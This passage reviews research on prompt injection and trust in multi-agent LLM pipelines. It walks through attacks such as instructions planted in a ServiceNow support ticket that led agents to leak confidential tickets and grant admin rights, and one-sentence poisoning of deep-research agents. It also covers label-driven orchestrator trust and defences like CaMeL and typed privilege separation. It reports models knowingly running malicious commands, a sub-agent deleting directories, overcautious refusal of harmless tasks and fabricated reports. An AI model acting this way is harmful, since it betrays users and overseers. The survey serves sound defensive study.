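The table omits one published AgentHarm figure for OpenAI Agents because that system's outcomes add up to 113%. In 11 of the 18 remaining comparisons, the multi-agent system completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent. Some of that difference came from failed attempts. LangGraph without an orchestrator, for example, attempted another 41% of the RedCode tasks and failed. Still, splitting a task among several agents doesn't always make a system less safe. The results vary more with how a framework handles plans and refusals than with the number of agents.

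### Requests from another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways a harmful command can reach a model with command-line access. A user could request it directly, the model could retrieve a document containing it, or another agent could read the document and pass the command on. The current version of the paper covers 18 models, all available by July 2025.

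| Route | Models that ran the malicious program |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These are shares of models, not of attempts. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked. Even if each attempt had only a 10% chance of working, there would be an 85% chance of at least one success in 18 independent attempts.

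The claim that models trust other agents more than documents therefore rests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, the three models that resisted the document but obeyed the agent. If the two routes were equally dangerous, all three models would differ in the same direction by chance one time in four. Results for individual prompts give the claim somewhat more support. The most effective prompt overall worked on all 18 models when it came through another agent. Its average success rate across the three routes was 85.2%, which implies that it worked in 28 of 36 cases (78%) through the other two routes.

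Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to models' implicit trust in their peers, but two features of the test could also explain it. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first agent sent. The first agent also passed on the command without the manipulative text that had surrounded it, so the second agent had less evidence of manipulation. Opus similarly missed warning signs that Haiku left out of its summaries.

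Wang and Mannby's results seem to suggest the opposite, since their main models were less likely to accept a peer's message than a sub-agent's result. But their peer offered information, whereas this one assigned work, and a model may follow a peer's instructions even if it would not rely on the peer's factual claims.

A follow-up test with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed the ranking. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool for one narrow network task. With all three models, the direct and document attacks still succeeded, but the attack through another agent failed because the receiving agent took only the detail it needed from the message. That attack worked again when the tool was a wrapper for a program with broader powers. The receiving agent's capabilities therefore mattered at least as much as its trust in other agents.

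Whenever the document or agent attack succeeded, the system also answered the user's original question correctly, so users would have had little chance of noticing. When asked directly to run the command, five models identified it as malicious and ran it anyway.

### A case in a commercial product

In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar weakness in Now Assist, a set of AI agents that the software company ServiceNow sells for work such as running help desks. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found the weakness, and the primary account comes from AppOmni. The company sells a product for monitoring such agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but its account describes a specific demonstration and the settings that allowed it.

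Costello planted instructions in a support ticket, using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, that agent could not carry out the instructions, so the system found another agent that could. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where the low-level user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email confidential data out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the testing.

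The attack worked because Now Assist agents, by default, act with the permissions of the person who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the text they are reading. When the administrator made a routine request, the agents therefore followed the instructions in the low-level user's ticket with administrator permissions. An ordinary access check would have stopped that user from opening the confidential ticket, but it would not stop an agent working for an administrator.

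Three defaults let the agents recruit each other: the available language models supported it, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and newly published agents were visible to their teammates. Many customers may not have known that they had built a multi-agent system. Other software has similar weaknesses. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that frameworks in which agents contact one another directly have no system for validating messages, which makes attacks through other agents very hard to detect.

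ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed that it was not a bug in the AI. That is fair, but it leaves each customer responsible for finding and changing the risky settings. AppOmni advises requiring human approval for powerful tools and keeping agents with different duties on separate teams. The published accounts describe a researcher's demonstration and report no actual theft by this method.

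### Research agents and user-written pages

Planted content can also influence an agent without containing any instructions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied systems that search the web many times and write a long report with sources. The harm in their tests was a skewed recommendation, which would lead to a harmful action only if a person, or a main model that can buy things, followed the report.

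Running many different searches may not protect these systems from a single bad page, because searches on the same topic often return the same discussion threads and videos. Across 176 questions, pages that the public can write on made up 17–23% of what three open-source systems retrieved.

The researchers simulated adding one short sentence to a frequently retrieved page, without altering the real web. The sentence promoted an invented product or business. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports.

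| System | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports naming the product, of those runs | Reports naming the product, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but those figures are from the middle column. The chance that a given report recommended the product was therefore between 22% and 37%.

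Co-STORM was the easiest to mislead once it had found the page. Its agents discuss the topic, and anything one of them cites enters a shared store of findings that another model uses to write the report. The planted sentence entered that store every time the system retrieved it. OmniThink selects only the passages most relevant to each part of its report, which filtered out some of the planted text. Systems that had retrieved the page were also more likely to repeat a plausible claim, naming an invented roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%.

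The agents named the product in 30–53% of the runs that retrieved the planted text, even when that text made up at most 4% of everything they read. A single claim among many sources can still reach the output because no other source contradicts it. If the claim praises an invented restaurant, for example, no genuine page will dispute it.

After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. It retrieved planted text in 99 runs and mentioned a non-existent compound in 46 reports (10%).

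They also looked for ways to detect the planted text. One common filter removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the planted sentences were more fluent than genuine posts, so the filter would have kept them and removed real users' comments. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because a poisoned report differed from the clean version by only a few lines.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often commercial research agents cite pages that the public can write on. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from such pages, and OpenAI Deep Research only 0.4%. A low citation rate is encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent can read a page without citing it. The researchers did not attack these agents, since that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web.

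### How far single models have improved

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and resistance to planted instructions has improved since then. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test. It did much worse when it had to operate a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

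If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded within 20 tries 98% of the time. The figures above rise more slowly than that, which suggests that the model consistently resists some attacks and is weak against others. A developer therefore can't calculate the risk of reading hundreds of pages from the rate for one page alone.

Later models did better in their makers' tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by another OpenAI model. Instructions hidden in content that agents process, such as emails, web pages and tool responses, succeeded 3.77% of the time. The rate for the mid-range Terra was slightly lower (3.32%), so a cheaper helper isn't necessarily easier to hijack. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September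 2026, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result up to then on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

These tests differ too much for a comparison between companies, but the overall direction of the results is clear. None of the figures is specific to instructions relayed by another agent. OpenAI's test of hidden instructions comes closest, because a sub-agent's report often reaches the main model as a tool response. But a raw web page containing an odd command looks different from a tidy report in which a helper has restated the command as the next step.

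Research has also paid less attention to attacks that pass between agents than to attacks on individual agents. Of the 116 papers that Chu surveyed up to April 2026, 26 were mainly about attacks on multi-agent systems and the wider ecosystem of tools and plugins, while 38 covered attacks on the models, memory and tools of individual agents. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions, which could happen if a helper saved planted text in a project file.

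For a planted order to cause harm through a helper, the helper has to pass it on and the main model has to act on it. If each happens 4% of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.16% of cases, and the helper has made the system safer. If the main model instead follows half of the instructions in its helper's reports, the attack succeeds in 2% of cases. Tests on raw web pages can estimate how often the helper passes orders on, but measuring how often the main model acts on them requires tests with real reports. If the planted content doesn't look like an order, the helper may pass it on almost every time, simply by reporting accurately what the page says.

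## How a helper's name and the main model's prior opinion affect trust

A main model that cannot check a report may rely on cues unrelated to its truth, such as the name of the model that wrote it. These cues can have more influence in a pipeline with several helpers, because the main model also chooses which helper to use.

### Choosing a sub-agent by its label

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* gave an orchestrator four sub-agents and let it decide which to consult, whose advice to take and which could change files. The orchestrator could not open or change files itself. One sub-agent had a careless or harmful private goal, while the other three served the user.

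The researchers wrote 63 tasks for each of 30 risk scenarios, 1,890 in all. The tasks combined seven ways of labelling the sub-agents, three goals for the risky sub-agent and three rules on how many sub-agents the orchestrator had to consult (at least one, exactly two or all four). Some tasks showed only neutral letters, while others showed a true or false model name, tier ("frontier" or "efficient") or statement about whether a sub-agent came from the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in up to three harnesses each, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

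The table shows how often the risky sub-agent gained each kind of influence in the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness, first with true labels and then with false ones. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Influence of the risky sub-agent | Model names swapped | Tiers reversed | Families reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted first | 21.9% → 33.5% | 12.3% → 33.9% | – |
| Received part of the work | 64.2% → 79.1% | little change | 62.3% → 77.7% |
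| Had its advice adopted | 56.2% → 70.8% | – | 55.4% → 70.4% |
| Determined the action taken | – | 14.6% → 18.5% | 18.1% → 25.3% |

When the four sub-agents came from different model families, orchestrators also gave the one from their own family about 20 percentage points more than an even share of the tasks.

In the paper's headline result, reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response from 25.9% to 74.6%. But a third of the tasks required it to consult all four sub-agents, including the risky one, so the 25.9% must measure something narrower than how often it heard from that sub-agent.

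The researchers attribute these shifts to the labels alone, but their comparisons don't fully isolate the labels' effect. In one published example, four cheap models from different companies carried the true tier labels, while four copies of Minimax-M2.5 carried the false ones. Each of the 63 task designs used the same line-up of models in every scenario, so each labelling condition has only nine designs, and repeating them across 30 scenarios can't average out a difference in line-ups. The model that judged most of the outcomes also saw the false labels.

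*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested the effect of a source's label by changing only the word for the source. Four models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, with an added line stating that nine experts, friends or other language models had all given a certain answer. When that answer was wrong, the models followed experts 36.5% of the time on reading comprehension and other language models 16.0% of the time. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, the figures were 39.0% and 15.5%. A helper is a language model, so its own label may earn it little trust, but it could gain more by attributing a claim to an expert.

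A shared family name can also influence a model directly. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a run in which a group of agents answered a science question and elected a leader. One agent, a Qwen model with the correct answer, voted for another Qwen model with a wrong answer and gave their shared family as its reason. It then adopted the wrong answer, and the group elected the second Qwen model and answered incorrectly. This single run illustrates the effect but does not measure it.

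### When the preferred sub-agent can act

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, a sub-agent that the orchestrator trusted could also receive permission to change files. In one run, a user wanted to free disk space, and a sub-agent falsely labelled as a member of the orchestrator's own model family ran a cleaning tool that deleted whole directories. The real family member only inspected the tool. A third sub-agent checked the work after the deletion, and the task ended as a success.

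When orchestrators adopted an unsafe recommendation, the dangerous action followed in 42.6% of tasks, compared with 12.2% when they did not. Once a sub-agent had completed such an action, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

When evidence from another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted that response or let it determine the action 72.0% of the time, averaged over the 16 systems. The risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 runs, under 3% of all valid runs. Even when the orchestrator consulted all four sub-agents, no evidence contradicted any response in 48.8% of tasks.

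The risk also spread further less often when the orchestrator changed course early. When all four responses had arrived and contradicting evidence was available, the risk spread further in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

The researchers tried three remedies with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator: hiding the labels, proving them genuine, and requiring a check before each file change. The table gives the harm score at the end of the task, from 0 to 100.

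| Harness | No remedy | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

The paper concludes that hiding the helpers' model labels helps most consistently, because it improved 20 of 24 scores. Most of those scores describe the process, such as whether the orchestrator noticed the risk. Final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses when labels were hidden. Proving the labels genuine raised harm in all three, probably because it made them more persuasive. The proof didn't show anything about the helper's goal, since a compromised helper can still be the model its label names.

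### Persuading a model with and without an opinion

A main model's own view of a question can protect it from bad advice. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested how much this protection depends on the persuader's ability. One model posed as a user and argued with an assistant for five turns about a contested topic, such as euthanasia or a wealth tax. The conversations were in Brazilian Portuguese, and the 13 assistants ranged from small to frontier models. Another model judged the assistant's final position.

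The researchers looked for topics on which an assistant had no prior opinion, meaning it stayed neutral when the simulated user argued for neither side. They found 55 pairs of assistant and topic and had each persuader argue both sides, making 110 conversations. For the second test, they sampled 200 pairs in which the assistant had taken a side, and the persuader argued the opposite side.

| Persuader | Success with no prior opinion | Success against a prior opinion |
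|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3% | 58.6% |
| Gap between strongest and weakest | 6.3 points | 12.4 points |

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that a persuader's ability matters mainly when it has to change an existing opinion. The results suggest this but don't establish it. If the conversations are treated as independent, each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap without a prior opinion could be due to chance, while the gap with an opposing prior opinion probably isn't. But the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Some apparent successes were probably noise too, since two identical runs of a conversation produced the same verdict only 79.1% of the time.

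Whether an assistant gave up an existing opinion depended more on which model it was than on which model argued with it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking did so in only 6–27% of conversations, whichever model argued with them. Llama 4 Maverick did so in every conversation with Opus and in 83% of those with Haiku. For a developer worried about persuasion, the choice of main model may therefore matter more than the choice of helper.

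### Why delegation leaves little to weigh against a report

A main model that delegates its reading often has no opinion on the facts that decide the task, because they are in files that only the helper has opened. Training may have taught the main model how password resets usually work, but not what a particular company's code does or which supplier sent a particular invoice. It may still hold firm general views, for instance that deleting customer records is dangerous, so a helper can probably mislead it more easily about a particular fact than about a general rule.

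Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, provide a formula that shows what the missing opinion costs. They ran more than ten million trials with 12 models and compared each model's answers before and after it saw an answer from outside. In simplified form, their result is

Odds after = (odds before)^w × pull of the evidence

The odds compare the suggested answer with an alternative, and w is the weight the model gives its earlier view. A model that follows Bayes's rule has w = 1. On arithmetic problems, the nine models measured had w between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their earlier views too little weight.

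Suppose a main model considers the true answer nine times as likely as a false one, and a helper's report multiplies the odds of the false answer by four. With w = 1, those odds become 4/9, a probability of 31%. With w = 0.4, the probability is 62%, and the main model switches to the false answer. If the main model had no prior opinion, the prior odds would be 1 and the probability would be 80% for any w. Following the helper would then be rational, provided that its reports deserve that much weight.

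A main model that hasn't seen a file has nothing to compare the helper's report with. By contrast, an assistant that is neutral on euthanasia in the persuasion tests knows the arguments on both sides and can notice a poor one.

A claim's plausibility also depends on what the model already expects. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), a model accepted a temperature of 22 °C fairly readily under normal expectations but needed much more social pressure to accept it when it expected a heat wave or a cold snap. A helper's early reports might set expectations that make a later false report easier to believe.

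Kawada and Kellis found that a model more readily accepts a wrong answer when it tends to make the same kind of mistake itself. If related models make similar mistakes, an orchestrator that favours helpers from its own model family will favour those whose errors it is least likely to catch.

A model may not act on its opinion, even when that opinion is correct. In the same experiments, models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer to a logic problem still used it 93–100% of the time.

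### Confident conclusions and empty reasoning

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when one model tried to persuade another, a confident conclusion could matter more than the reasons given for it. They had Hunyuan-7B argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly, then replaced Hunyuan-7B's reasoning with other text.

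| Text added to the persuader's message | Receiver switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| One conclusion sentence, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

Adding padding to a message produced most of the gain in persuasiveness that adding reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion produced more. The content of the added text still mattered, because adding another model's reasoning, which could conflict with the message, made the message less persuasive than adding nothing.

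The researchers also examined attention, a measure of how strongly a model draws on each token when it produces an answer. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, each token of the conclusion received 0.63% of the attention on average, compared with 0.03% for each token of the explanation. When the researchers masked the conclusion, a receiver that had switched its answer no longer did so. However, attention doesn't prove what caused an answer, and masking the conclusion may have just removed the suggested answer from the message.

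The receiver in these tests was a small model that had to reply with a single letter, so it could not write out any reasoning about the argument before answering. In a wider comparison, models with an optional reasoning mode were 3.4 points less likely to accept a wrong answer when the mode was on, and 10.4 points less likely when the persuader also shared its reasoning. A frontier main model that reasons before acting may therefore be much harder to sway with padding.

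### From conversations to pipelines

Zhao and colleagues had several models try to persuade one another and found that weaker receivers gave in more often, while weaker persuaders were not clearly less effective. Nogueira and colleagues found the same for assistants without an opinion. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* reports that an orchestrator may give a helper influence because of its label, before seeing any of its work. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a small helper has little influence over a strong main model.

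The success rates are less likely to carry over to helpers. The persuader in the Portuguese conversations posed as a user, whom assistants learn to please in training, and could adapt its arguments over five turns. A helper usually sends one report and lacks a user's authority. Most of the topics were also matters of opinion, whereas helpers mostly report facts.

A helper could also be more persuasive than a simulated user because sub-agent reports often arrive as tool results. Kawada and Kellis found that models gave their earlier views less weight when a value arrived as a tool result than when a user stated it.

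Passing an argument through another model can weaken or strengthen it. In one chain tested by Zhao and colleagues, arguments for a wrong answer to a factual question persuaded the final model 54.2% of the time when delivered directly, but only 19.6% of the time through an intermediary. In a chain ending in DeepSeek-R1, arguments on matters of opinion succeeded 10.9% of the time directly, 23.5% through one intermediary, 31.7% through two and 21.2% through three. Swapping the two intermediaries lowered the 31.7% rate to 22.2%, so results from one chain don't reliably predict results from another.

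A change in what a model says may also be a poor predictor of what it does. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with agents about a political or social question and then gave them an unrelated task. Agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably change their later work more. Web research took an average of 96 seconds after a persuasive conversation, 61 seconds after a neutral one and 83 seconds with no conversation, so the neutral conversation changed the average time more than the persuasive one did. A helper's advice usually concerns the task itself, so it might affect actions more directly, but only a test of those actions can measure that effect.

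## Pipeline designs that limit what a helper can do

A builder can protect a main model by restricting in advance what a helper's report may contain or what actions can follow from it. Most published designs against planted content take this approach, so they offer some protection even if the main model believes everything it reads. The harness in *Under the Influence* instead had the main model rate each piece of advice.

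Suppose a company wants 40 laptops, and four suppliers, A to D, send quotations. A helper reads them, and a main model that can place orders and make payments acts on its report. The true totals are £34,000 for A, £31,000 for B, £36,000 for C and £33,000 for D, so the company should buy from B. Someone has planted content in C's quotation. If the helper reports in free text, it might pass on an instruction, such as to pay C a deposit first, or a false fact, such as a price of £28,000 for C. The designs below deal with planted instructions much better than with false facts.

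### Handling text without reading it

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes material around and carries out the privileged model's actions.

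The privileged model never sees what the quarantined model writes. If the user wants a summary of an email, the privileged model arranges the task using only variable names. It tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as variable 1. It then has the quarantined model summarise variable 1, and the controller stores the result as variable 2. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to show variable 2 to the user.

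Willison allowed one exception. The quarantined model may choose from a fixed set of categories, because software can check that its answer is one of them before passing it on.

The proposal included no measurements, and Willison called it "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also works only if the user's request is safe, and the request isn't safe if someone has tricked the user into pasting text an attacker wrote.

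### Six patterns and what they leave open

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into six design patterns, including the dual-model design. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | Where untrusted text goes | Who acts | What planted text can still change |
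|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Results never return to the model | Software, from a list of preset actions | Nothing, if it is only in the results |
| Plan, then execute | To the model, after it has fixed its list of actions | The model, following the list | Details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | To a separate helper for each document | Software, or a model that sees only checked answers | The answer about that document |
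| Dual model | To a quarantined model | Software, at the privileged model's request | The contents of a variable |
| Code, then execute | To helpers that a program calls | The program | The values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | To the model, until the system removes the user's prompt | Software, using the model's query | The query |

In one map-reduce example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate helper reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file sent to accounts, but that file can't affect the answer about any other file. They rightly point out that an attacker could achieve the same without prompt injection by supplying an actual invoice, but the accounts department may still pay a bill it doesn't owe.

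They also describe an assistant that screens job applications. One helper reads each résumé and reports facts such as years of experience in a set format. An applicant can no longer plant an instruction to reject everyone else, but can still trick the helper into overstating their experience.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss how these designs reduce an agent's usefulness but don't measure the reduction. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little by planning first, because its choice of actions rarely depends on what the emails contain. A coding agent loses more. In the safest design they consider, it sees outside code only as a strictly formatted description (with method names limited to 30 characters, for example), without explanations or worked examples. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current language models, and advise developers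 to build agents for particular applications.

### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues implemented the code-then-execute pattern in 2025 with CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and uses a quarantined model to extract information where necessary. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. A policy uses those labels to allow or deny each tool call.

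For the laptops, the helper might extract the four prices, and the program would then compare them and order from the cheapest supplier. Planted content can't add a deposit, because the program has no such step. A policy could also require the payment account to come from the company's own records, which would stop a quotation from substituting a different one. But if the helper extracts £28,000 for C, the program orders from C. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "branch steering" for cases like this, where untrusted data affects which of the program's existing steps are taken.

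They also found a gap when an orchestrator and its sub-agents each run CaMeL separately. The orchestrator's program can insert text from a document into its request to a sub-agent. The sub-agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so planted text that was only data for the orchestrator becomes an instruction for the sub-agent. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the request and sends it through a second channel, as variables that the sub-agent's privileged model can't read.

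Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much these designs reduce task completion when nobody is attacking. They used AssetOpsBench, which has 112 usable tasks about managing industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo, their own set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
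|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

On average, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion from 79% to 55% on AssetOpsBench and from 68% to 35% on MultiAgentDojo. These figures are for CaMeL without any policies, and adding policies might block more tasks. Fable refused 52 of the harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, which partly explains its low scores on that benchmark. On the other 45, multi-CaMeL reduced its completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

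Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models lose less performance under the restrictions and that adding the second channel reduces performance only modestly further. GPT-5.5's results support the first conclusion, although Fable lost 20 points on AssetOpsBench. The second conclusion depends on the model, since adding the channel lowered GPT-4.1's score by another 16 points on AssetOpsBench and 13 on MultiAgentDojo.

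Without CaMeL, the attacks in MultiAgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time, averaged over the five models. Running CaMeL in each agent cut this to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero, so the second channel stopped about nine more attacks in 4,745 runs. GPT-5.5 completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks with the defence, for no measured gain in security, because no attack had succeeded against it even without CaMeL. But the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may not resist stronger ones. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it may be most useful against untested attacks.

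Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. If a result showed that the task needed another step, the program couldn't add it. Some failures also produced wrong information. When a sub-agent had no data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the orchestrator's program continued as usual. A main model reading the reply might have noticed the substitution.

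One of the paper's examples of success has a similar problem. The user asked the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main model, wrote the feedback into its program before any agent had fetched the pages, and it praised Dora's site for its "clean design". Apart from the planted text, the page contained only a line of introduction and an email address. Multi-CaMeL blocked the planted instruction, but the main model invented its feedback because it couldn't read the page.

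### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

Many tasks require the main model to know something about the untrusted material. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) describe a design in which a helper may read anything but only the main model can act. The main model can read the helper's answer if it consists only of numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a list that the builder has vetted. The helper can return several such values, but the design limits their number so that an attacker can't use them to spell out a message.

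Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. The attacks worked on the unrestricted versions at the rates shown and never worked on the restricted ones.

| Agent | What the helper returned | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
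| Calendar | Meeting times from a fixed list | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Bug fixing | Type of bug, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

The calendar agent lost no performance because a list of time slots gives the main model almost everything it needs. The bug-fixing agent solved 81 problems instead of 123, because a line number can show where a bug is but not what users expected the program to do. The shopping result is less informative because the agent could probably have managed without the reviews. The researchers had GPT-4o write them and added them to an existing test whose score depends on whether the product matches the user's request.

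The shopping agent had some protection against false content because it used the median of the review scores. One false score usually made little difference when a product had many reviews. This works only with several independent sources, and an agent reading a bug report or a supplier's quotation usually has no other source to compare it with.

A free-text field in a form can still carry orders, so the builder has to restrict each field as well as the overall format. The form should also let the helper report that it couldn't find an answer. In *SPA* (2026), a helper without tools has to return one object that fits a set form, and its instructions tell it to mark a failure explicitly if the form allows this. Without that option, a helper that couldn't find a laptop's price would have to enter a number anyway.

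### A wrong choice in two bits

Suppose the laptop helper has to fill in a form with each supplier's price, delivery time in days, and whether a warranty is included. The form has no field for an instruction to pay a deposit, but the helper can still enter a false price. If it enters £28,000 for C, the main model orders from C, and the company pays C's actual price of £36,000, which is £5,000 more than B would have charged.

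A stricter builder might let the helper return only the letter of the best supplier. A choice among four options carries at most two bits (log₂ 4). The form can carry about 97 bits if prices have up to five digits and delivery times up to two, and a 500-token note can carry up to about 8,300 bits if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But the helper can still answer "C", and the company still loses £5,000. In the Crawford–Sobel example with a bias of 0.04, the best equilibrium needed only four messages, so a four-way limit wouldn't have restrained that adviser.

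Limiting the helper to a fixed list of options caps the loss at the cost of the worst option. The builder should therefore focus more on what the options are than on how many there are. For example, a choice among four suppliers might cost the company at most £5,000, while a yes-or-no answer about whether to pay a fraudulent £200,000 invoice carries only one bit but can cost £200,000.

A narrower report also gives the main model less to check. The model might detect from the form that C's price is well below the others, but a single letter gives it nothing to compare.

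Opening the source would help with this, as it did in Wang and Mannby's tests, but a main model that opens C's quotation also reads any instructions planted there. For some facts, ordinary software can check the source instead. It could search the quotation for £28,000, which would expose a price the helper had made up. If the planted content includes that figure, the company needs a record from elsewhere, such as a price C confirms before the order goes through.

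### Closed lists that improve performance

Restricted advice can still be useful. To improve performance, Koyluoglu trained the adviser for Samaya AI's financial research agent to fill in a form from fixed lists. The adviser reads the user's question and chooses one of four overall strategies, some settings such as answer length, and items from a list of 103 directives, such as covering every company named in the question. Software turns each choice into a fixed sentence and adds it to the main model's prompt. The main model does the research and may ignore the advice.

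The directives mattered most. Ideal advice, written with knowledge of the correct answers, raised the agent's score on essential points from 63.0% to 69.3% on a validation set. With the directives removed, the score was 62.6%, so the rest of the form added nothing by itself.

In another test, the adviser helped a small model buy products on a simulated shopping website, and the share of perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%. The form in this test also had fields for values such as a shirt size, which the adviser copied from the user's request. Copying is safe while the adviser reads only the user's own words, but if it filled the same fields from a web page, planted text could reach the small model.

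Advice from a fixed list may still not suit the task. On database questions, the advice raised accuracy from 40.0% to 43.1%, but it sometimes did harm. In most of those cases, the main model applied a directive where it didn't fit, for example by adding a table the question didn't need.

### Checking the action instead of the report

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) lets the main model read anything and checks the actions it attempts. For each action, the system records whether details such as the recipient or account number came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. A classifier compares this pattern with past runs and allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear. For unclear cases, the system first checks whether the same details appeared in legitimate runs. If the case is still unclear, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

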